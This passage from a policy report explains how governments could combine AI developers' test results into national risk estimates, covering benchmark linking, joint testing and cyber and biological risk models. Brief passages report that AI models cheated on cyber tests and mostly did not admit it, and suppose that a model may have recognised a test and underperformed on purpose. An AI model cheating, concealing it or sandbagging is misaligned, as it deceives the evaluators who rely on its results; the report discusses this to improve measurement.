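| AI developers | How soon would you notice the misuse and close the accounts? What records could you give investigators, and how quickly? Which customers would suffer if you suspended the model? |
| Hospitals and water companies | Which services depend on the affected software? How long could you operate without it? Who would restore your systems, and how long would that take? |
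| Insurers | What would you pay before and after reinsurance? Which reinsurers would owe you money? Which losses do your policies exclude? |
| Government | How many people might die or fall ill? What losses would nobody have insured? How many emergency teams, water tankers and spare hospital beds are available? |

Developers would have to assume that the attack had succeeded. Otherwise the easiest answer would be that their safeguards would have stopped it, and the exercise would become another safety report. They could make that argument separately, with evidence. They would not have to estimate deaths or financial losses, which they are badly placed to do.

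The hospitals and water companies should answer before the insurers, because the size of a claim depends on how long the systems are down. The government could then ask all insurers to assume the same recovery time. It would also have to estimate the harm that no insurance policy covers, which in this scenario could include most of the harm to patients.

Anonymity would work less well for developers than for insurers. Hundreds of insurers answer the Treasury, but an AI scenario might involve only five or six developers, and readers could easily guess which one gave a particular answer. The government could publish a range without names, but its own analysts should see the names so that they can question outliers. The government would also need a legal power to require answers from developers, since the Treasury's power covers only insurers.

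Financial supervisors may be the first to set common disaster scenarios. In October 2026 the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Banks and insurers are already used to stress tests, but a financial test probably wouldn't show how long a hospital could manage without its computers.

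### Totals without probabilities, and protection counted twice

The Ashburn scenario's $14.6 billion loss has no probability attached, so nobody can place it on an exceedance curve or use it to calculate an average yearly loss. Nobody can rank the scenarios by risk from their losses alone, either. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, had losses of about $1.5 billion. If an attack like that were 20 times as likely as the one in Ashburn, it would add about twice as much to the average yearly loss, despite costing about a tenth as much.

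The Treasury asked about a different event, so the increase from $1.5 billion to $14.6 billion also does not show that terrorism risk grew tenfold in a year. An AI data call could avoid this problem by setting one new scenario each year and repeating one from an earlier year. If hospitals could work without their computers for four days in 2027 and nine days in 2029, the government would know that this part of the country's defences had improved, even if it still did not know how likely an attack was.

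Totals can also be too low when several firms count on the same protection. Suppose two insurers in one corporate group share a reinsurance policy that pays up to $100 million. Each expects to lose $80 million in the scenario and reports that reinsurance would cover all of it, so the supervisor's total net loss is zero. But the group would lose $160 million and recover only $100 million, so the total should be $60 million.

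The British exercise found this sort of dependence, even though the market as a whole seemed to have spread its risk well. No single reinsurer was responsible for more than 10 per cent of participants' gross losses from any one event. But Business Quarter reports that some insurers shared reinsurance with other companies in their group, and that it was unclear how much each would receive if several suffered losses together. Some also expected help from a parent company that had no contractual duty to provide it. The PRA did not test whether these parents could afford to help under the same conditions.

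In an AI disaster, the shared protection might be a small number of skilled people. Suppose all 80 hospitals and water companies in the scenario plan to hire the same security firm, which can restore a system in five days. Each reports a five-day recovery, and each would be right if it were the only victim. But if the firm has 15 teams, it can help only 15 organisations at a time, and the last five would not recover until day 30. The government could discover this by asking every organisation to name its security firm and asking the firm how many teams it has. It should then give insurers the longer recovery times, because estimates of claims based on five days would be far too low.

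## Putting different AI tests on one scale

A common scenario specifies what an AI system did, so a government can't use it to learn which real models could do the same. To find that out, officials have to compare results from developers who mostly run different tests. They can link the results statistically, have several testers examine the same model, or have one tester examine every model.

### Linking two tests through a shared model

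Examiners face a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the pupils' ability and the papers' difficulty together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts AI models on a single scale of ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

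*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is the test's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes the difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, whatever the slope.

In the invented example below, both tests have a slope of 1. Models A and B have never taken the same test, but a third model, the anchor, has taken both tests.

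| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Ability relative to the anchor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anchor | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Model A | 70% | Not taken | 0.85 |
| Model B | Not taken | 50% | 1.10 |

With a slope of 1, *C* − *D* is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. On test 1 the anchor's odds are 50 to 50, or 1, and A's are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so A lies 0.85 above the anchor. On test 2 the anchor's odds are 25 to 75 and B's are 50 to 50, which is three times the anchor's. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so B lies 1.10 above the anchor. B is therefore the more capable model, although its raw score is 20 points lower than A's. For the tests each model did not take, the formula predicts that B would get 75 per cent on test 1 and A about 44 per cent on test 2.

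This ranking is fragile. If the anchor had scored 30 per cent on test 2 instead of 25, A and B would have tied. On a test with 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a score like that by about four points, and a different rule for scoring refusals could move it further. The ranking also depends on the slope. If test 2 had a slope of 2, the same scores would put B only 0.55 above the anchor, and A would rank higher. An analyst can't work out the slope from a single anchor, so they need several models of different ability that have taken the test.

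The method's main assumption is that both tests measure the same ability. If test 1 is about fixing failed experiments, test 2 is about planning an attack, and the anchor is a poor planner, B would be rated too highly because of the anchor's weakness. The calculation would still produce a number, and these four scores alone would not reveal the error.

### How Epoch AI fits its index

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which linked 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The team had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. They gave every model and benchmark the same starting values, then adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.

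Many sets of values fit equally well. Adding five to every ability and every difficulty, for example, changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes two points on the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Scores have meaning only relative to one another, so a model at 160 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model at 140.

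The current version covers 41 benchmarks and uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best guess. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to be included. Scores close to 0 or 100 are less useful because models of very different ability can share them.

Epoch AI compares two real benchmarks of equal difficulty to show how slope affects scores. When a model's ability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 48 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A reader who saw only the raw scores might think the improvement on ARC-AGI was more than twice as large.

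The single scale fits the data fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 71 per cent of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 results. But they built the scale from those same results, so this is a weaker check than predicting new ones. The exact formula doesn't seem to matter much for the broad order. *Messier* (2026) used results from individual tasks and a simpler formula with no slope, and its ranking of 74 models had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. Even with a correlation that high, two closely matched models could easily swap places.

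### Where one number misleads

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Which model is more capable therefore depends on what a government is worried about. By late October, Claude Fable 5.1 had a general score of 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI warns that scores can shift a little when it adds new data and refits the index, even for models with no new results, so a national record would need to state which edition of the index each score came from.

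Models that score about the same on the index can also differ a good deal in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

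If the later round was about the same size as the earlier one in October, which had only 11 tasks, the 17-point gap would amount to less than two tasks' worth of marks. Still, there are good reasons to expect such gaps. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models for the benchmark. Real tasks also require a model to gather context and decide what matters. A serious cyberattack probably has more in common with those tasks than with exam questions.

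The index could miss some dangerous models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. For example, a model that was excellent at designing proteins but poor at everything else would look harmless.

The index has an advantage over any single benchmark for spotting trends, because it can continue after models reach the top of one test and developers move on to another. Ho and colleagues tested its ability to detect faster progress on simulated data. Their method usually detected a sudden doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but when nothing had changed, it still raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right, because a minister who acted on every alarm would soon stop trusting them.

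### A separate scale for cyberattacks

The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built a separate cyber index that adds 34 benchmarks, as described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Many of the results come from developers' own reports, which makes this the closest existing attempt at what a national analyst would have to do.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how much preparation the data needed before the tests could be put on one scale. On most of the tests, a model had one attempt at each task, but on OpenAI's simulated networks it passed if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 81 per cent of the time.

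Tests can be linked even if their rules differ from one another. If every model gets 16 attempts on OpenAI's networks, the formula treats them as an easier test. Problems arise when models take the same test under different rules. OpenAI changed the set-up of one group of hacking challenges between its o3 and GPT-5 models, and Epoch AI sensibly treated the old and new versions as separate tests. Other tests then have to connect the older models to the newer ones. Undisclosed test conditions are so damaging because an analyst can't separate two versions of a test without knowing that there are two.

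Impossible tasks also distort scores. In the ExploitGym benchmark, models try to turn 898 software flaws into working attacks, but its creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws. Epoch AI treats 65 per cent as full marks, so a raw score of 39 per cent becomes 60 per cent.

After these adjustments, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better at building attacks. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The tests available at the time were also too easy to show the gap, which became clear only when harder ones appeared.

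Even this index covers only part of the danger. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it, and the tests mostly measure the second skill. The best models had nearly maxed out every benchmark Epoch AI could find for finding flaws in source code. Epoch AI also had to leave out a result from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed every time. The index uses the average number of steps a model completes, and the institute didn't publish that figure for Mythos Preview.

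The way an analyst divides up the tests also affects the result. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. The cyber index counts the UK institute's hacking challenges as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. That may be reasonable, but a developer could gain more influence over a national scale by reporting one large test as six small ones.

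The cyber index can't help a government rank hazards, either. Epoch AI stretches each specialised scale so that it rises at the same overall pace as the general index. The cyber index will still show a sudden jump by one model, but it can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than mathematical ones over the long run. A biology scale built this way would have the same limitation. It could show which model was best at biology, but scores of 160 in biology and 160 in cybersecurity would not indicate equal danger.

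A biology scale would also have weaker links. Much of the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI would rest on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's two scores for GPT-6 Astra on that test, 55.8 and 63.1 per cent, are 0.30 apart on the scale of the worked example, more than the 0.25 gap between models A and B. This uncertainty would affect every comparison that relied on the link.

Anthropic seems to have had a similar problem. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, describes Anthropic's internal version of the index, which covers about 300 models and adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal scores can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

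### Several testers and one model

Joint testing can measure how much of a score comes from the tester, which statistical linking usually has to assume. Two institutes might give the same model the same test and get 60 per cent at the first and 50 per cent at the second. On the log-odds scale, the second institute's set-up is harsher by 0.41. If the first institute then gives another model 70 per cent, an analyst can estimate that the second would have given it about 61. This works only if the harsher set-up affects both models equally. The effect would differ if, for example, the second institute counted refusals as wrong and one model refused far more often.

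Governments have started on this through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that ran a pilot before its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes led the work and tested one model as a proof of concept for international testing. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. That matters for a national picture because most developers' published results are in English, and a safeguard that works in English may not work in Swahili or Korean.

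The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists the subjects tested as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that three members of the network, including the AI Office, ran the cyber tests. Participants used tasks from public benchmarks and focused on methodological problems rather than on which model did best.

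These exercises are therefore useful for checking test methods, much as laboratories weigh the same block of metal to check their scales. They weren't meant to give governments a ranking of models, and they don't. Tests of agents need this kind of check more than tests of chatbots do, because the tester has to choose the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the software that connects the model to the task. Unfortunately, checking a method on public tasks is weak evidence of how two institutes' results would compare on the secret tasks that matter most for national security.

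In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests mainly measured how models behave, including whether they mislead users, can be jailbroken or help with simulated misuse, and not whether they could build a weapon.

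Each company found strengths as well as weaknesses in its competitor's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were easier to jailbreak than o3 but good at respecting the order of priority among instructions.

OpenAI's tests for made-up facts show most clearly why combining scores is risky. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more of them and made more mistakes. Which company did better depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer. OpenAI also ran these tests without web browsing, so the results don't show how often the models would mislead someone using them with a search tool. Both companies said they weren't aiming for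 exact like-for-like comparisons, partly because each knew its own models much better than the other's.

All the models in that exercise are now several generations old. Because a comparison goes out of date so quickly, a government would have to arrange a new one every few months to keep developers' tests linked. Rival developers may not agree to that, especially when one of them expects to do badly.

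### One tester for every model

A simpler approach is for one organisation to run the same tests on every developer's models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. Unless the report says otherwise, the institute repeated each task ten times with each model.

A fixed set of tests makes trends easy to read. The best models completed fewer than 5 per cent of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40 per cent by mid-2025. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish on their own was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute has since said the doubling time has shortened and that recent models have exceeded its earlier trends.

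A single tester can also compare safeguards, which developers describe too differently for anyone to link their reports statistically. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It found weaknesses in every system it tested.

These are probably the most consistent published results on dangerous abilities, but outsiders can't use the trends report to compare companies. The institute says it aims to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Most of its charts track the best result to date and don't rank every model. This approach may help the institute keep developers' cooperation, which it depends on for access.

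The institute has been more specific in separate reports on single models. It described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. GPT-5.5 performed almost the same as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The institute then tested the newer version that Anthropic gave to partner companies in April, which performed clearly better than GPT-5.5. The institute had used the same set of tasks and reached two different comparisons within weeks, both accurate for the versions tested.

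A tester who sees every model's work can also apply the same rule to cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute checked cheated on cyber tasks, and most didn't admit it when asked. If one developer removed successes gained by cheating from its scores and another left them in, the second developer's model would look more dangerous even if the two were equally capable. Statistical linking would not correct this, because a final score doesn't show how the model got it.

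In China, Shanghai AI Lab has tried a broader version of the same approach. Its 2025 study ran the same tests on models from several developers in seven areas and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none were for cyberattacks. In biology and chemistry, the lab couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most of the models.

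The zones can show which hazard is worse only if the lab drew the lines at equally dangerous points, and there is no agreed way to do that. A yellow result in persuasion and a green one in hacking therefore do not by themselves show that persuasion is the worse hazard. The zones are still attractive to a government because they seem to allow such comparisons, which the Epoch index does not. The lab also develops AI models, so it has an interest in the results. The study is old by the standards of the field, and its cyber results are no guide to models such as Mythos.

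### The blind spots of a single tester

The same test settings do not suit every model equally well. The UK institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers (software that gives a model tools and divides up its work) raised success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40 per cent compared with a basic set-up. A tester who used one basic scaffold for every model might badly underestimate those designed for a better one. The institute accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

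Consistency therefore means losing some accuracy. That loss is often acceptable when ranking models or following a trend. For deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, it would be safer to also let each developer, or a specialist company, try to get the highest score it can. The government could then record and label both scores.

A single tester might also overlook a whole kind of attack, and every model's result would then have the same gap. Florida's hurricane modellers all work from the same standard houses, but there are seven of them. The UK institute keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, for good reasons, so few outsiders can notice what the tasks leave out.

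The institute's results can be partly checked against other estimates. The institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Mantell and Stewart report an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI's cyber index includes the institute's results, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

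### Downloadable models as long-term anchors

Open-weight models could make all these methods easier to combine. Anyone can download one and retest it years later, whereas companies alter closed models and eventually withdraw them. A government could choose three or four open-weight models as anchors and ask each developer to run its dangerous-capability tests on them as well as on its own models. Developers would share only the scores, so their test questions could stay secret.

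This would also give developers less reason to test half-heartedly. A developer that gave every model too little time would get low scores for the anchors too, so its own model's position relative to them might hardly change. It could still cheat by testing only the anchors thoroughly, which would make its own model look weaker. To catch that, the government's testers would have to rerun some of the tests on both the developer's model and the anchors.

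The anchor models would need to be replaced periodically. An open-weight model might score zero on the hardest tests, which would show only that the tests were too difficult for it. A government could add a stronger anchor every six months or so and keep the old ones for a while, so that some models had always taken both the old and new tests. The scale would then be weakest at the top, where the newest closed models are, because no open-weight model would yet be good enough to link their results.

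## From test scores to an estimate of national harm

A common scale can show that one AI model is better at hacking than another, but not how much damage either will do. To estimate that, an analyst also has to know how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each successful attack would do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark links a score to a concrete threat, such as helping a professional hacker to disable critical infrastructure.

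Developers' safety policies don't provide the probabilities and losses needed to estimate national harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the policies of twelve companies, and all twelve get less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk the company accepts. Many use words like "severe" without defining them. Even a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk. A government that wants these figures therefore has to estimate them itself or find someone who has tried.

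### One ransomware scenario, step by step

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies.

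In that scenario, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to restore the files and to keep them private.

The team divided the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. Eleven of the 14 tactics are essential here. The risk model assumes that two of these, which are preparation, always succeed. The other nine include getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network and encrypting files. Each has a probability of success that assumes the earlier stages succeeded, and multiplying them gives a 6.4 per cent chance that the whole attack works. That is equivalent to nine stages with a 74 per cent chance each. Small gains at every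 stage compound, so if AI raised each one to 80 per cent, the chance that the whole attack works would double to 13 per cent.

The remaining inputs are the number of attacks and the damage each one causes. The team assumed that without useful AI, ten such gangs would each make 200 attempts a year, which gives 128 successful attacks in total. A victim spends about $650,000 on recovery. About 30 per cent of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the average ransom cost across all victims is $165,000. Together, these costs come to about $0.8 million per successful attack, or $102 million a year.

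Some of these inputs are uncertain. One security company's estimate of the average ransom payment was about four times another's. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether the result implied a plausible income for the criminals. Each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs. If everyone in the trade brought in about that much, total ransoms would be roughly $600 million, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This suggests that the ransom figures are about the right size, but it doesn't check the recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

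The $102 million is also a worldwide figure. A country with 3 per cent of the target companies might account for about $3 million of it, but only if the gangs chose targets evenly and the country's companies were as well defended as those elsewhere.

### How experts turned benchmark scores into damage

To account for AI, the team used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each uncertain input, experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated the input's new value if the gangs had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

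The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates, with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence level. They then discussed their answers and estimated again, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

The experts disagreed on questions that no benchmark could settle. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs. Others replied that the hardest part of joining the trade is being accepted by an established ransomware network, not the technical work, and that one network had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some thought AI would let gangs attack far more often, while others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attention. Some estimates also had only a very weak link to the benchmarks. The team used Cybench to estimate ransom payments, partly because it includes cryptography puzzles, but conceded that the size of a ransom probably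 has little to do with either benchmark.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance of success at each stage. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Probabilities can't exceed 100 per cent, which may explain part of the difference. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for the easiest task as for the hardest.

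Studies like this take weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their answers with the human experts' answers. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If one group's figures for gangs, attempts and damage are each 2.2 times as high as another's, its total is more than ten times as high. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

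The last step is a simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. Because each draw uses only one expert, the results include the views of someone who is pessimistic about everything instead of averaging them away. The table gives the results for the simulated experts, with AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025.

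| Input | Without useful AI | With AI (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gangs | 10 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m | $0.28m to $1.84m |
| Total yearly damage | $102m | $9m to $1,749m |

The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom. The range for human experts would probably be wider, since the simulated experts disagreed with each other less.

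On these estimates, there is a 5 per cent chance that the *average* yearly damage exceeds $1,749 million. This is different from a loss of that size happening one year in twenty. An exceedance curve needs the chance of an extreme year, which Murray and colleagues did not model separately. They list this as a limitation because a few very costly attacks could account for much of the harm.

AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It reduced the estimates for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, and the team attributes these decreases partly to the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. The decreases look more like a fault in the method than a real effect of AI. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggests using the results to compare scenarios and set priorities.

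### An estimate for all cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied a similar method to cybercrime as a whole. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that public access to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to that cost.

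The evidence on capability came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 per cent. Most of the other inputs, including how AI changes the number of attacks and how much safeguards reduce access, were the paper's own assumptions.

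The result is proportional to the $500 billion figure. Across the range for that figure alone, the added damage could be about $14 billion to $136 billion. Anterola and colleagues are therefore confident only that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in damage. Even this conclusion depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers.

They also found that Cybench had become too easy, with a top score of about 93 per cent, up from 55 per cent when SaferAI did its work. A risk model that relies on it will soon show no increase in danger, however capable AI becomes. To fix this, the experts would have to repeat their estimates with a harder test.

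### Biological attacks and the virology forecast

Anterola and colleagues decided they could not defend any number for biology. Police, insurers and security companies have records of many cyberattacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. Nobody can observe how often people attempt such attacks, how often they succeed or how many people die.

Their risk model divides an attack into six stages, and the existing tests mostly cover planning and laboratory problems. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of planning correctly and a 1 per cent chance of completing the hardest practical stage. Help that raised the planning figure to 100 per cent would increase the overall chance of success by only a ninth, while help that raised the practical figure to 5 per cent would multiply it by five. A very high score on planning questions may therefore matter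 little for national risk, even if a modest improvement at the hardest stage could matter a great deal.

The hardest stage may also be less of an obstacle than it looks, because attackers can sometimes choose between routes. If two independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance of working, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one works. A risk model that included only one of them would underestimate the danger.

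Trials with people come closer to measuring the whole process. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 improved participants' scores for written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the test and underperformed deliberately.

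In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters about the link between AI test scores and epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and fell back to about 0.4 per cent with stronger AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders.

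Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but further testing showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. Newer models have scored higher.

Taken literally, the experts' estimate of the risk had already increased fivefold by the time the institute published it. But experts who thought this level was years away may have assumed that AI would by then also be able to do much of the laboratory work. If they learned that AI had reached the virology score early and without that ability, they might reasonably lower the 1.5 per cent estimate. Only a new survey could show how many would. Forecasts that depend on a test score should probably expire once an AI model reaches that score, so that someone has to survey the experts again.

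### Why developers' probabilities cannot simply be added

Suppose developers did publish probabilities, and three each reported a 1 per cent yearly chance that their model would contribute to a catastrophic attack. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent. But all three developers may have the same event in mind, such as an attack by one terrorist group that would use whichever model was available. In that case the total is still 1 per cent. Because the same reports could mean a national risk of 1 per cent or nearly 3 per cent, each developer would have to describe the event as well as its probability.

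Averages can mislead even more. Suppose an attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of success with each of two models and a 2 per cent chance with a third. The average is 0.73 per cent, but an attacker who can choose will use the third model. An attacker who made a separate, independent attempt with each model would have a 2.2 per cent chance, and one who combined the models' strengths might do better still.

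If the first two developers halved their figures, the average would fall slightly and the danger from this attacker would not change. A government would do better to spend its effort on the third model. But not every attacker knows which model is most useful, so the true figure for a mixed group of attackers would lie between the average and the maximum.

A missing report is also much more serious when attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose a fourth developer publishes nothing, and analysts think its model could give the attacker anything from a 0 to a 5 per cent chance. The average for the four models would then be between 0.55 and 1.8 per cent, but the attacker's best chance could be anywhere from 2 to 5 per cent, because the three published reports establish only the minimum.

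Open-weight models limit how much other developers' safeguards can reduce the risk. If anyone can download the third model, its developer can't add safeguards to copies already downloaded, and better safeguards on the closed models won't bring the attacker's chance below 2 per cent. Anterola and colleagues represent access with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher than 1 for downloadable models. On their central assumptions, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level to keep the added cyber damage below $1 billion a year. They had no measurements showing whether any company's controls are that effective.

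### Baselines, shared failures and better defences

Developers' figures may also use different baselines, since some developers report only the risk added by their newest model. If the yearly chance of an attack was 1 per cent before AI was any help and three releases each added 0.2 percentage points, the latest report would show only the last 0.2-point increase, although the yearly chance had reached 1.6 per cent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing everything with a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. Over time, though, it will become harder to say what crime would have looked like without AI.

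Thousands of organisations may rely on one AI model, and a fault in it could affect all of them on the same day, even without an attacker. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious AI failure. If the failures are independent, about ten will have one in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. If they all depend on the same model and fail together, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 fail. The average is ten a year in both cases, but only the simultaneous failure could overwhelm a country's emergency services.

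*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concludes that dependence on a few AI models is the one truly new problem for insurers. A developer can't estimate this risk from its tests, because the risk depends on who uses the model and whether they have a backup. But the developer has a customer list, which a government could ask for.

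AI could also reduce the harm, because the same AI that finds flaws for attackers can help companies repair them. Neither of the two cyber estimates includes this in its main figures, but Anterola and colleagues tested how much it might matter. About 73 per cent of their $67.9 billion estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most advanced. If defences prevented half of the added damage from those crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, mostly from more skilled attackers.

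The timing of the harm matters as well as its size. Murray and colleagues left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If so, the harm could peak soon after a new model's release and then decline, and a single yearly figure would not show the months when hospitals and power companies were most exposed.

### False precision or useful disagreement

These problems are an argument for rejecting the numbers altogether. A figure like $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, but one of its inputs could be wrong by a factor of five. People who quote it will probably drop the caveats, and a minister might choose between two policies based on a meaningless difference in their estimates. Having a number can also make people pay less attention to whatever the risk model leaves out. For example, an entirely new kind of AI attack has no baseline, and Murray and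 colleagues accept that their method can't handle such attacks.

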